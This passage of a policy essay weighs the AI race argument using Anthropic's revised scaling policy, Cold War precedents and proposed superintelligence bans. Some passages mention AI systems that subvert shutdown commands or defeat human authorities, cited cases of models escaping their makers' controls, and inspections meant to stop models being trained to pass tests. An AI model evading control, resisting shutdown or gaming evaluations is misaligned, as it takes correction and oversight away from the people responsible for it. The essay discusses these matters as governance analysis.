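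How much regulation slows a country down depends on the rule. Suppose the United States is six and a half months ahead of its rival and both advance at the same speed. A rule that adds a month of testing before each release cuts the lead once, to five and a half months, as long as developers can work on their next models during the testing. But a rule that slows all American research by 10% sets the country back 1.2 months every year and would eliminate the lead in a little over five years. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to rules that slow research itself, but a weak one to testing before release, which SB 1047 would have required.

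The third assumption is about security. Abiri argues that weak rules would leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems that nobody can control, even if they helped it develop AI faster. An American law would not stop a Chinese developer from creating these dangers, but it could reduce those from American models, which are the most capable.

Accepting the argument can lead a country of any size to weaken its own AI rules. British speeches are unlikely to make China spend more on AI, but a British government that accepted the argument could weaken British rules immediately.

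### Anthropic's promise to pause

Companies also use the race argument about one another. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules for developing more powerful models. The company wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause.

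Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if a responsible company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

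An appendix lists the cases in which the company will delay development. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to wait if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, but has not yet matched their safeguards itself.

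Anthropic used to commit to restraint whatever its rivals did, but now does so only under certain conditions. These would be hard to meet, since it would need strong evidence about every serious rival. It doesn't promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a company is under most pressure to cut corners, as the formal race models also suggest.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change defends it, noting that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that the old policy read as unconditional, which makes the change "massive". Both have a point. Anthropic could always have cancelled the promise, but breaking it without first cancelling it would have been embarrassing. In April Anthropic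 clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but competitors deciding whether to slow down cannot rely on that freedom as they could on a promise.

Anthropic also gave reasons that had little to do with its rivals. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a single company might be unable to protect its models from the most skilled attackers. Another reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Talk of a race with China helped create that climate, so the race argument may have indirectly weakened Anthropic's promise by reducing the chance of a law that would bind every company.

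Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it changed its promise because of what it expected other companies to do. This is good evidence that race reasoning can loosen a safety commitment, but not that it has led Anthropic to build any model sooner.

### From taking part to winning

The five premises behind the race argument support the modest conclusion that a country should take part in frontier AI, but people who use the argument often ask for more than participation.

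| Aim | What would achieve it | What its supporters also have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Do not abstain | Some frontier development | Nothing beyond the five premises |
| Stay level | Matching the strongest rival | That being slightly behind is much worse than being level |
| Win | A lead that rivals cannot close | That such a lead is possible, would last, and is worth the added danger |

The original argument compared taking part with staying out, so it does not show how much a country should do. The benefits and dangers of each further increase in effort have to be weighed separately. For example, a country might gain security by building one strong laboratory but add mostly danger by trying to extend a six-month lead to a year.

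Anthropic's public statements show how the aim can change. In 2023 Dario Amodei argued against abstaining, telling Congress that a pause would hand American power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In March 2025 the company told the White House that it supported efforts to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". It was replying to a government that had already made dominance its goal, and may partly have been echoing it. British ministers have made a similar jump. Kendall argued against retreating from AI, while Lloyd told the Lords that Britain's ambition to lead the world in AI would keep the country safest.

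Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI. Arbel and Tokson quote his claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that the AI does not quite do what people want. The claim may be true of a particular system, but as a general rule it would justify any speed, because it does not depend on how badly aligned the AI is.

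Whether two countries keep raising their AI spending can depend on what each is aiming for. Suppose each spends 100. If both want only to match the other, neither has a reason to spend more. If each insists on spending 10% more than the other, the first moves to 110, the second to 121, and the first to 133. After four moves each, they are spending about 195 and 214, and the country in the lead will be overtaken at the next move. Spending would stop rising only when one of them ran out of money or changed its aim.

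Some supporters of winning the race offer a separate reason for it. The AI Action Plan claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. If that is right, a country has a reason to want to be first, though the benefits must still be worth the danger of getting there. The plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious finish when astronauts landed on the Moon. Harding also recommends the space race as a model, but for the rules that the two rivals managed to agree on.

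### Who gains from the argument?

Defence suppliers, AI companies and some of the people who make the argument gain from it. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI one worth $249 million, while both were urging the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, then launched a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates and oppose policies that the fund says would help China.

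Companies can use the argument to defend opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company that holds it. Since both are supposed to beat China, a government cannot choose between them on that aim alone.

Someone who stands to gain from a claim can still be right. If the head of a defence company would warn about China whether or not it was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. Listeners should return to their earlier view and look for better evidence, rather than conclude that China is harmless. Critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, works on global catastrophic risks and has close links with Anthropic.

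In the missile gap debate, for example, the Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and it would operate many of the weapons built in response. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower estimates. Someone who looked only at motives could have dismissed all three. Aerial and satellite photographs helped to settle the question. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, writes in the Cambridge essays that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as firmly as real dangers abroad.

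### Would the race happen anyway?

Supporters of the race argument can reply that countries would compete over AI even if nobody called it a race. Harding herself thinks that competition is inevitable. Much of the investment is also commercial. The Pentagon's 2024 request for AI was about 0.2% of what five American technology companies expect to invest in 2026, and those companies are mostly competing with each other for profit. Arbel and Tokson accept that ordinary competition would continue without the race story, but they expect that developers would spend more time testing their systems. If they are right, the story affects how carefully companies build AI more than whether they build it.

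Another reply, from Aschenbrenner, is that a secure lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Anthropic's appendix at least contains a plan for using that time, although it doesn't define a "significant" lead. The AI Action Plan aims for dominance, which has no obvious point at which a country could say it was far enough ahead to slow down.

The most useful reply is that a country can take part in the race without giving up safeguards. *Regulate or Compete?*, a post on American AI policy, argues that the United States should keep its lead and regulate AI, even if regulation costs some innovation. In the Cambridge essays, Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and peer, points to aviation, where strict testing and regulation developed alongside new technology. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but want governments to weigh its costs and benefits as they would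 for medicines or cars. People who make this reply can still defend taking part, but they give up the claim that a country must remove its safety rules to compete.

The critics' case does not justify ignoring AI. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns in the same essays that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. Britain could reject the arms-race argument and still invest in chips, testing and public services.

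### Telling talk from incentives

Governments and companies have real reasons to compete, and they also talk about competition, so it is hard to tell whether the reasons or the talk led to a particular decision. Some observations would help distinguish the two.

| What to look for | If talk drives the race | If incentives drive it |
|---|---|---|
| News that the rival is weaker or less ambitious than people thought | Governments slow down or change their plans | Development continues at much the same speed |
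| Competition between companies in one country | Much gentler than competition with foreign rivals | Just as fierce |
| A verifiable offer of mutual restraint | The rival accepts once it trusts the offer | The rival refuses or cheats |

The missile gap gives the critics some support on the first test. Bird and Bird report that the corrected estimate gave the US government a new basis for planning its weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963, so the mistaken belief had mattered. Anthropic's policy favours the other side on the second test, because the company justified it by what other developers might do and did not single out China. Nobody has yet tried the third test on the Chinese government.

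Another test would show whether companies mean what they say about China. A company that opposes a state law only because it fears falling behind should accept a similar rule that binds all its competitors, including Chinese companies that sell models in America. If it still objects, its real reason is probably the cost.

Britain could help supply better evidence. In the late 1950s, its intelligence analysts had much the same information as the Americans but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately because they started from different assumptions. They did less well on shorter-range missiles. AISI already measures how capable Chinese models are, but Britain would also need people who study Chinese budgets and plans closely enough to judge independently what China is trying to build.

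## Has a country ever held back while rivals went on?

Countries have held back from powerful weapons while a rival carried on. Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons, and Sweden decided against building an atomic bomb. It is harder to tell what they lost by holding back, and whether they would have done it without other weapons or a strong ally to rely on. Britain did build its own atomic bomb, and in that well-documented case ministers defended the decision with arguments that their successors now use about AI.

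### The Union Jack on the bomb

British scientists helped develop the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but in August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with close allies. Two months later Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told a ministerial committee that Britain had to have its own bomb, "whatever it costs", with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". These words are not in the minutes. According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy study of cabinet decisions on the bomb, they come from Sir Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser who attended the meeting and recalled them on television in 1982.

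A small group of ministers formally decided to build a British atomic bomb on 8 January 1947. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) describes the country's finances as desperate and notes that the ministers in charge of spending did not attend. Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been pressing President Truman for international control of the bomb since August 1945, and he kept seeking American cooperation while Britain built its own.

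Fear of the Soviet Union was one of Britain's reasons for building the bomb, but in 1947 only the United States had one. NATO was two years away, and no treaty obliged Washington to defend Britain. Ministers worried mainly that they could not count on the United States, so their case was closer to the modern case for sovereign AI than to the race argument.

Ten years later Aneurin Bevan, Labour's spokesman on foreign affairs, made a different case. He had once said it would be "madness" for Britain to explode a hydrogen bomb, but in October 1957 he asked his party's conference to reject an anti-bomb resolution because it would send a Foreign Secretary "naked into the conference chamber". According to Time's *Foreign News*, he argued that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would poison Britain along with everyone else, so he wanted a chance to influence both. He still wanted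 to get rid of the bomb, but thought a country with nothing to give up would find it harder to persuade others. The conference backed him by a large majority.

### What influence did the bomb buy?

Britain's clearest gain from building nuclear weapons was American cooperation. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and much more powerful weapons in 1957. In 1958 Congress relaxed its ban on sharing nuclear secrets, and the two governments signed a sharing agreement that is still in force. The United States had less reason to keep secrets from a country that had already worked many of them out. Good relations between President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also helped, as did lobbying by scientists and officials on both sides.

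The best evidence for Bevan's argument came later, in 1963, when Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Britain would probably not have taken part in the negotiations without a bomb.

There is much less evidence that the bomb helped Britain restrain the United States, as some ministers had hoped it would. In 1956, four years after the first British test, American financial pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt. In 1958 Britain did obtain an agreement that the two governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in the UK, or British forces armed with American warheads. *A matter of joint decision* traces the origins of this agreement. Britain could have asked for much of it without a bomb, because the bases were on its soil.

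The bomb didn't make Britain independent for long either. Britain had its own warheads, but the United States gained a good deal of influence over the missiles that carried them. In February 1960 the cabinet cancelled a British missile, Blue Streak, and chose to rely on an American one, Skybolt. Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain 144 of them in return for the US Navy's use of Holy Loch in Scotland, according to The National Interest's *The Pressures of Nuclear War Almost Broke the U.S.-UK Alliance*. At the end of 1962 the Americans abandoned Skybolt, and Macmillan had to negotiate for another American missile, Polaris. When Britain later bought its successor, Trident, the Carter and Reagan administrations used the price negotiations to influence British defence policy.

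The technology also kept advancing. The United States tested its first hydrogen device a month after Britain's first atomic test, and in 1954 Winston Churchill's cabinet decided that Britain needed a hydrogen bomb too. Rivals would likewise overtake a British frontier AI model within months. An old atomic bomb could still destroy a city, but an AI model that falls behind the frontier loses much of its value for cyber defence.

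### Giving up biological weapons

Britain stopped producing biological weapons in 1943, when it had as many as it wanted. A defence minister later told Parliament that it had "unilaterally abandoned" all offensive biological and chemical weapons in the late 1950s (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). A cabinet committee took the decision in 1956, but there was "no sharp cut-off" afterwards, according to official guidelines quoted in The Independent. In 1963 ministers reversed the decision on chemical weapons, but nothing came of the reversal.

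Giving up offensive biological weapons was hardly a bold sacrifice for Britain. *Britain and Biological Warfare*, a review of Brian Balmer's history of the programme, describes repeated delays, shortages of money and a gradual drift away from offensive work. By 1956 Britain also had atomic bombs, so it could threaten retaliation without biological weapons.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His officials thought these weapons were slow and unpredictable in battle, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

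Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. This is an awkward case for Bevan's argument, because Britain had no such weapons to bargain with and still produced the draft. But it could not keep the draft intact. The draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, and the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Governments signed the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972.

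A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight reserve plants that could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. A defector exposed it in 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

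This case supports the race argument more than any other here. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after the United States had stopped, then signed a convention banning such weapons and broke it the whole time it was in force. Yet it is hard to say what the United States lost by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not have reached any part of the country except Alaska. Vaccines, which the convention allowed, might have protected people from those weapons, but more American biological weapons would not have. The Soviet weapons could reach Europe, so much of the danger from the cheating fell on America's allies.

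It is unclear whether Moscow would have behaved differently if it had believed Nixon, because the papers on the Soviet decision are still secret, as Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. He attributes the decision partly to Soviet biologists who used military arguments to bring genetic engineering into a backward scientific system, a motive that had little to do with the United States. American intelligence made matters worse by using a double agent, even after November 1969, to tell Moscow falsely that the American programme was continuing in secret.

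The two experts who know the programme best have written that these messages "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg, one of the two, later told Congress that, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the false messages did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true if the messages led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax without affecting its decision to cheat. The episode is poor evidence of how a rival responds to restraint it can verify, because Moscow had no inspectors in American laboratories and was receiving false reports that the work continued.

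### Sweden decides against the bomb

Sweden's position was closer to Britain's in AI, since it was a rich country of modest size facing a much stronger rival. It began nuclear weapons research in 1945, and in 1954 the head of its armed forces publicly asked for the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided. They put off the decision for years and allowed only research they called defensive, which kept the option open. Sweden gave up that option when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while the Soviet Union, across the Baltic, went on adding to its arsenal.

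Sweden decided against building a nuclear bomb partly because it would have taken money from the aircraft and conventional forces that the country also wanted. There was also opposition inside the governing party, especially from its women's organisation. Many Swedish officials also expected the West to help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden was officially neutral and stayed out of NATO until 2024, but it secretly cooperated with Western armed forces. Historians disagree about how far its leaders counted on American protection.

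If they did count on American protection, Sweden gave up little by holding back, because American weapons deterred an attack. If they did not, Sweden is a much stronger example, since it gave up the most powerful weapon of the age with a hostile nuclear power nearby. Either way, it gave up the ability to retaliate on its own, but it never needed to retaliate and it kept its independence. It was also still heard internationally. Alva Myrdal, its chief disarmament negotiator, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

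### A race that outlived its reason

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, began partly as a race against Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In March 1944, over dinner at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. *Rotblat Account* describes his shock.

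Fear of a German bomb was already fading in 1943 (Byers, 2002, *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*). British scientists learned that summer that Germany would not get one, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), but the Americans did not accept what little the British told them. Caution was reasonable at that stage. Joseph Rotblat said he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut (quoted in Underwood, 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*).

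When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers accused him of spying for the Soviet Union, but he disproved the accusation and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, no other scientist left for moral reasons. His colleagues told him that they wanted to see whether the theory worked, that a bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

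The war with Japan gave the Manhattan Project a real purpose after the German threat was gone, so continuing wasn't irrational. But most of the people who had joined because of Germany stayed. Better intelligence about a rival changed American plans in the missile gap, but it changed almost nothing here, because the project had acquired other purposes and thousands of people were already working on it.

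The same could happen with AI, since American laboratories have commercial reasons to keep going regardless of what the Chinese government does. A government that joins the race because of a particular rival should therefore decide in advance what evidence about that rival would make it stop.

Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, and he had no reason to think it would. He left because he no longer accepted the purpose of the work. A country could refuse to build superintelligence for the same reason, but this moral position would not by itself make anyone safer.

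### The 14-day rule

In the Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Hunt cited a British precedent for setting limits early. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. Hunt credited his account to Baroness Harding, according to Parallel Parliament. He said that embryos survived in the laboratory for only two days when Warnock proposed the limit, so she settled the moral question before the technology arrived. He added that the rule became a competitive advantage for British research.

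That is plausible, because the rule allowed a good deal of research. Germany banned almost all embryo research in 1990, while British scientists could work freely up to a clear limit. Other countries adopted the British limit without a treaty. This is encouraging for supporters of a ban on superintelligence alone, which would also prohibit something nobody can yet do.

But the 14-day limit was easy to keep because for about thirty years no laboratory could reach it. Researchers first came close in 2016. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its blanket opposition to going further, and Britain's fertility regulator has since proposed extending the limit to 28 days. The rule is therefore weak evidence that a country will keep a limit once doing so means giving something up. A limit set in days is also easy to check, whereas there is no agreed way to measure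 how close a model is to superintelligence.

A limit on AI would also come late. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the House that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years earlier, and that governments had not followed it. In 1984 no company's future depended on keeping embryos alive for a month. Several of the world's richest companies now openly aim to build superintelligence, and they would resist a limit much harder than embryologists did.

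### How closely do these cases resemble AI?

| Technology | Military value | Ease of checking | Commercial value | Danger to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Large plants and tests are visible; stored warheads are not | None in bombs, considerable in reactors | Accidents and retaliation |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a state with nuclear weapons | Very hard, because vaccine research looks similar | None in weapons, large in biotechnology | Leaks and epidemics |
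| Embryo research after 14 days | None | Fairly easy in licensed laboratories | Small so far | None |
| Frontier AI | High, possibly decisive | Large data centres are visible; what they train is not | Very high | Possible loss of control |

Countries found it easiest to give up weapons they thought they didn't need. Britain and the United States gave up biological weapons but kept nuclear ones. None of these countries gave up a technology when it expected that doing so would let a rival dominate it and it had no other weapon or ally to rely on. Sweden came closest, though how close depends on how much protection its leaders expected from the United States. These cases show that states can abstain, but they don't refute the claim that a state would be unwise to abstain from a technology that brings a decisive strategic advantage.

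The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying comparison when it comes to checking whether a rival has held back. One of its main parts, Biopreparat, was nominally a civilian organisation. A commercial data centre could provide similar cover, though it is much harder to hide than a germ laboratory.

The biggest difference between AI and the weapons that countries gave up is its commercial value. Anthrax, for example, had no commercial market. Nuclear energy did have commercial promise. According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the head of the British government's scientific research department told the King's private secretary in February 1945 that it would replace coal and oil. But Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its reactors. AI companies may find it harder to give up the dangerous technology and keep the profitable one, since the model that earns their revenue could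 also be the dangerous one.

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after fatal accidents in 1937 and 1979, even though a technology that endangers its owner ought to be easier to give up. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, caught plague in an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people, and all three died. Zilinskas reports that the authorities then moved the institute to an island. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Neither accident threatened the Soviet state itself, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would threaten the state that built it. But a government that has seen only small accidents may likewise look for a safer site instead of stopping.

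These few cases are also famous ones, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Historians know about the Soviet programme because people defected or talked, and a programme that stayed secret would be missing from the record. Countries that never seriously considered a weapon leave little evidence either.

An ally's protection may also work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. American bombs could deter an attack on Sweden without the United States sharing them. An American lead in AI might similarly deter an attack on Britain, but British cyber defenders would still need access to the best American models, which the United States can withhold.

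## What lies between racing and opting out?

Sweden and the United States each gave up a type of weapon without asking Moscow for anything in return. Conditional restraint is less demanding, because a country offers to hold back only if its rivals verifiably do the same, and continues its own work until they agree.

The objection that rivals will not stop is much weaker against an offer to stop if they do than against stopping alone. A country that stops alone bears the losses whatever its rivals do, but if it only offers to stop and they refuse, it can carry on developing frontier AI. Someone who opposes even the offer because of the race has to argue that rivals would accept it and then cheat.

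The harm a country could do by cheating depends largely on how long its project stays hidden. Suppose inspectors had a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, a figure invented for illustration. They would need five months on average. If the United States were seven months ahead when both countries froze their work, a Chinese project that continued in secret at its old pace would still be two months behind if inspectors found it after five months, and American laboratories could start again. But there is about a 21% chance (0.8^7) that the project would stay hidden for all seven months, long enough to catch up, and it would advance further each month if AI had begun to speed up research.

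The American lead gives this protection only if both countries freeze development where it is. A ban on superintelligence alone would let Chinese laboratories legally catch up to the permitted limit, and anyone who cheated after that would start level with the Americans. The United States would therefore have reason to prefer a freeze, while China would have reason to prefer a ban on superintelligence alone.

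In the stag hunt, countries hold back only if they trust each other to do so. Governments without that trust would need a clear limit, a way to check on each other and a response to cheating.

### Where should the limit be?

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it. According to Mondaq (2026), the bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, subvert, get round or otherwise defeat the relevant human authorities. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

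This definition identifies the systems that people fear, but it is hard to apply in time. Nobody can be sure that a model could defeat the British state until the model exists, and by then the ban has failed. The draft therefore also restricts "precursors" to superintelligence. These include computing power and a system's ability, without real human direction, to hack, manipulate people into dangerous acts, acquire money, or develop weapons or similarly risky technology. The draft also bans automated AI research, because such research could make superintelligence much easier to build.

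These clauses put the limit well below what the word "superintelligence" suggests. Anyone who set out to materially improve an AI in one of the listed skills would commit a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. Models that get better at programming usually get better at hacking too, so a company that only wanted a model that programs better would have to take precautions, and might still face a charge of recklessness. The draft would let companies use AI to help build their next models if a person approved each important stage in advance, but not if the AI shaped the research by itself. Depending on how courts read it, a ban on superintelligence could come close to a ban on building frontier models in Britain. The version before Parliament has the same definition but may differ from the draft elsewhere.

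Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sponsor the American bill that combines a pause with a ban. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. It also covers systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection is fair, since Sanders's office justifies the bill with cases in which existing models escaped their makers' controls. Congress could answer it by raising the threshold for the ban, but that would bring back the danger of noticing a dangerous system too late.

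A limit on computing power avoids these disputes over definitions, since a developer can calculate beforehand whether training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation and distillation lets a small model copy much of what a large one can do. Governments could use computing power to decide which models to inspect, and capability tests to decide which to stop.

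### Could anyone check?

Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that a moratorium would be unenforceable. According to Parallel Parliament's record, he reached this view after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. He had only four minutes to speak and did not give their reasons. Lord Markham's reason was that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme.

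Whether Markham is right depends on how many chips the work needs. The table uses the same assumption as before, that one chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Computation needed | With 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | With 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (the American threshold) | 290 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 290 days | 29 days |
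| 10²⁸ operations | 790 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use little more than a megawatt of electricity, so a determined cheat could probably hide a training run at the American threshold. A million chips would use more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and the site would almost certainly be visible to satellites. If superintelligence needs a thousand times the computation of the American threshold, Markham is wrong about how easy it would be to hide. Nobody knows how much it needs, and the amount will fall as methods improve. A ban might therefore be enforceable for some years and then gradually become unenforceable.

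Inspectors who find a data centre also need to know what is being trained there, and ControlAI's draft would help British inspectors find out. Companies that supply large amounts of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers, how much each one used and, as far as they knew, what for. They would also have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system there. They could also forbid its developer from watching or recording the test, which would make it harder for developers to train models to pass.

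These powers would stop at the border. An international version would need China and the United States to let foreign inspectors examine their most valuable models, despite the risk to their secrets. Inspectors could learn a lot without seeing the models by counting chips, because only a few factories make the best ones and their shipments could be tracked. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of chips past American controls, and as China makes more of its own, the count would depend increasingly on Chinese cooperation.

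"Unenforceable" is probably too strong for a limit on very large training runs. The word fits better if "moratorium" means a halt to all advanced AI research, which people can do with modest equipment. Tarassenko himself wanted the government to consult on giving AISI a legal right to test companies' models. Britain would need a similar right to show other countries that it was keeping an agreement.

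### Answering a cheat

If a country cheats on an agreement, the simplest response is to start racing again. The United States can threaten this credibly because it could quickly resume work on the world's best models. Britain could make the same threat, but no rival would worry much.

Other penalties would fall directly on the cheat. ControlAI's draft would fine companies up to £18 million or a tenth of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, but a fine does not deter a foreign government. To deter governments, the draft calls for any treaty to let its members pressure countries that stay outside, but it does not specify how.

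Lord Clement-Jones offered the Lords a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty did not become universal until 2009, though he told the House that every country had signed it within two years. Its members pressed others to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, so a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. Members of an AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way.

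That would be a serious penalty for most countries but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design the best chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply American companies, but both depend on American protection. A coalition without the United States could therefore punish almost any country except the United States itself, which is the most likely to build superintelligence first.

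### A British ban that doesn't wait

The main proposals differ in whether they require a country or company to act before others have agreed to.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Does it wait for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence and its precursors in Britain | The ban does not; the government must also seek a treaty |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI until rules exist | No |
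| Hassabis's pause | AI development | Yes |
| Amodei's pacing | The speed of frontier development | Outside evaluators do not; the slower pace does |
| Burnham's Manchester Compact | No stated level of ability | Yes |

Sobel's bill would impose a unilateral domestic ban, though it is often presented as a route to a treaty. Under ControlAI's draft, the ban would start three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban with arrangements for inspection, and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should likewise ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

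The September letter from more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not rule out narrower measures against risks to national security.

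Narayan told the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said that the country lacks the energy and data centres "to build superintelligence in this country" and that its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports the remarks and quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a company that trains on their work without a licence, but the company is unlikely to have committed a crime. Getty Images sued Stability AI over training but dropped that part of its case after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

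Narayan's argument is stronger on energy and data centres. But if Britain can't build superintelligence, it would lose almost nothing in the race by banning it, so ministers can't reject the ban on the grounds that it would let China win. They can still say that banning something Britain can't build would achieve little. Narayan's later claim that a country reduces the risk only if it builds "this stuff here" is consistent with his conference remarks only if he meant frontier AI that falls short of superintelligence.

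The precursor clauses give ministers a better reason to object. They could affect Google DeepMind's current work in London, and Google could avoid them by moving that work abroad, since the draft would not apply to work done wholly outside the UK. Supporters of the ban would do better to defend or narrow the precursor clauses than to insist that the bill does not affect other AI.

Ministers have used a version of the race argument against emergency powers too. Members of the Lords proposed letting the government shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to essential services or human life. The Cabinet Office replied, according to Mondaq, that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing AI elsewhere. That is true, but it's a poor reason to reject a power meant for emergencies in Britain. A hospital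 might need the government to switch off a dangerous system in a British data centre even if other countries kept theirs running.

### What happened in the Commons?

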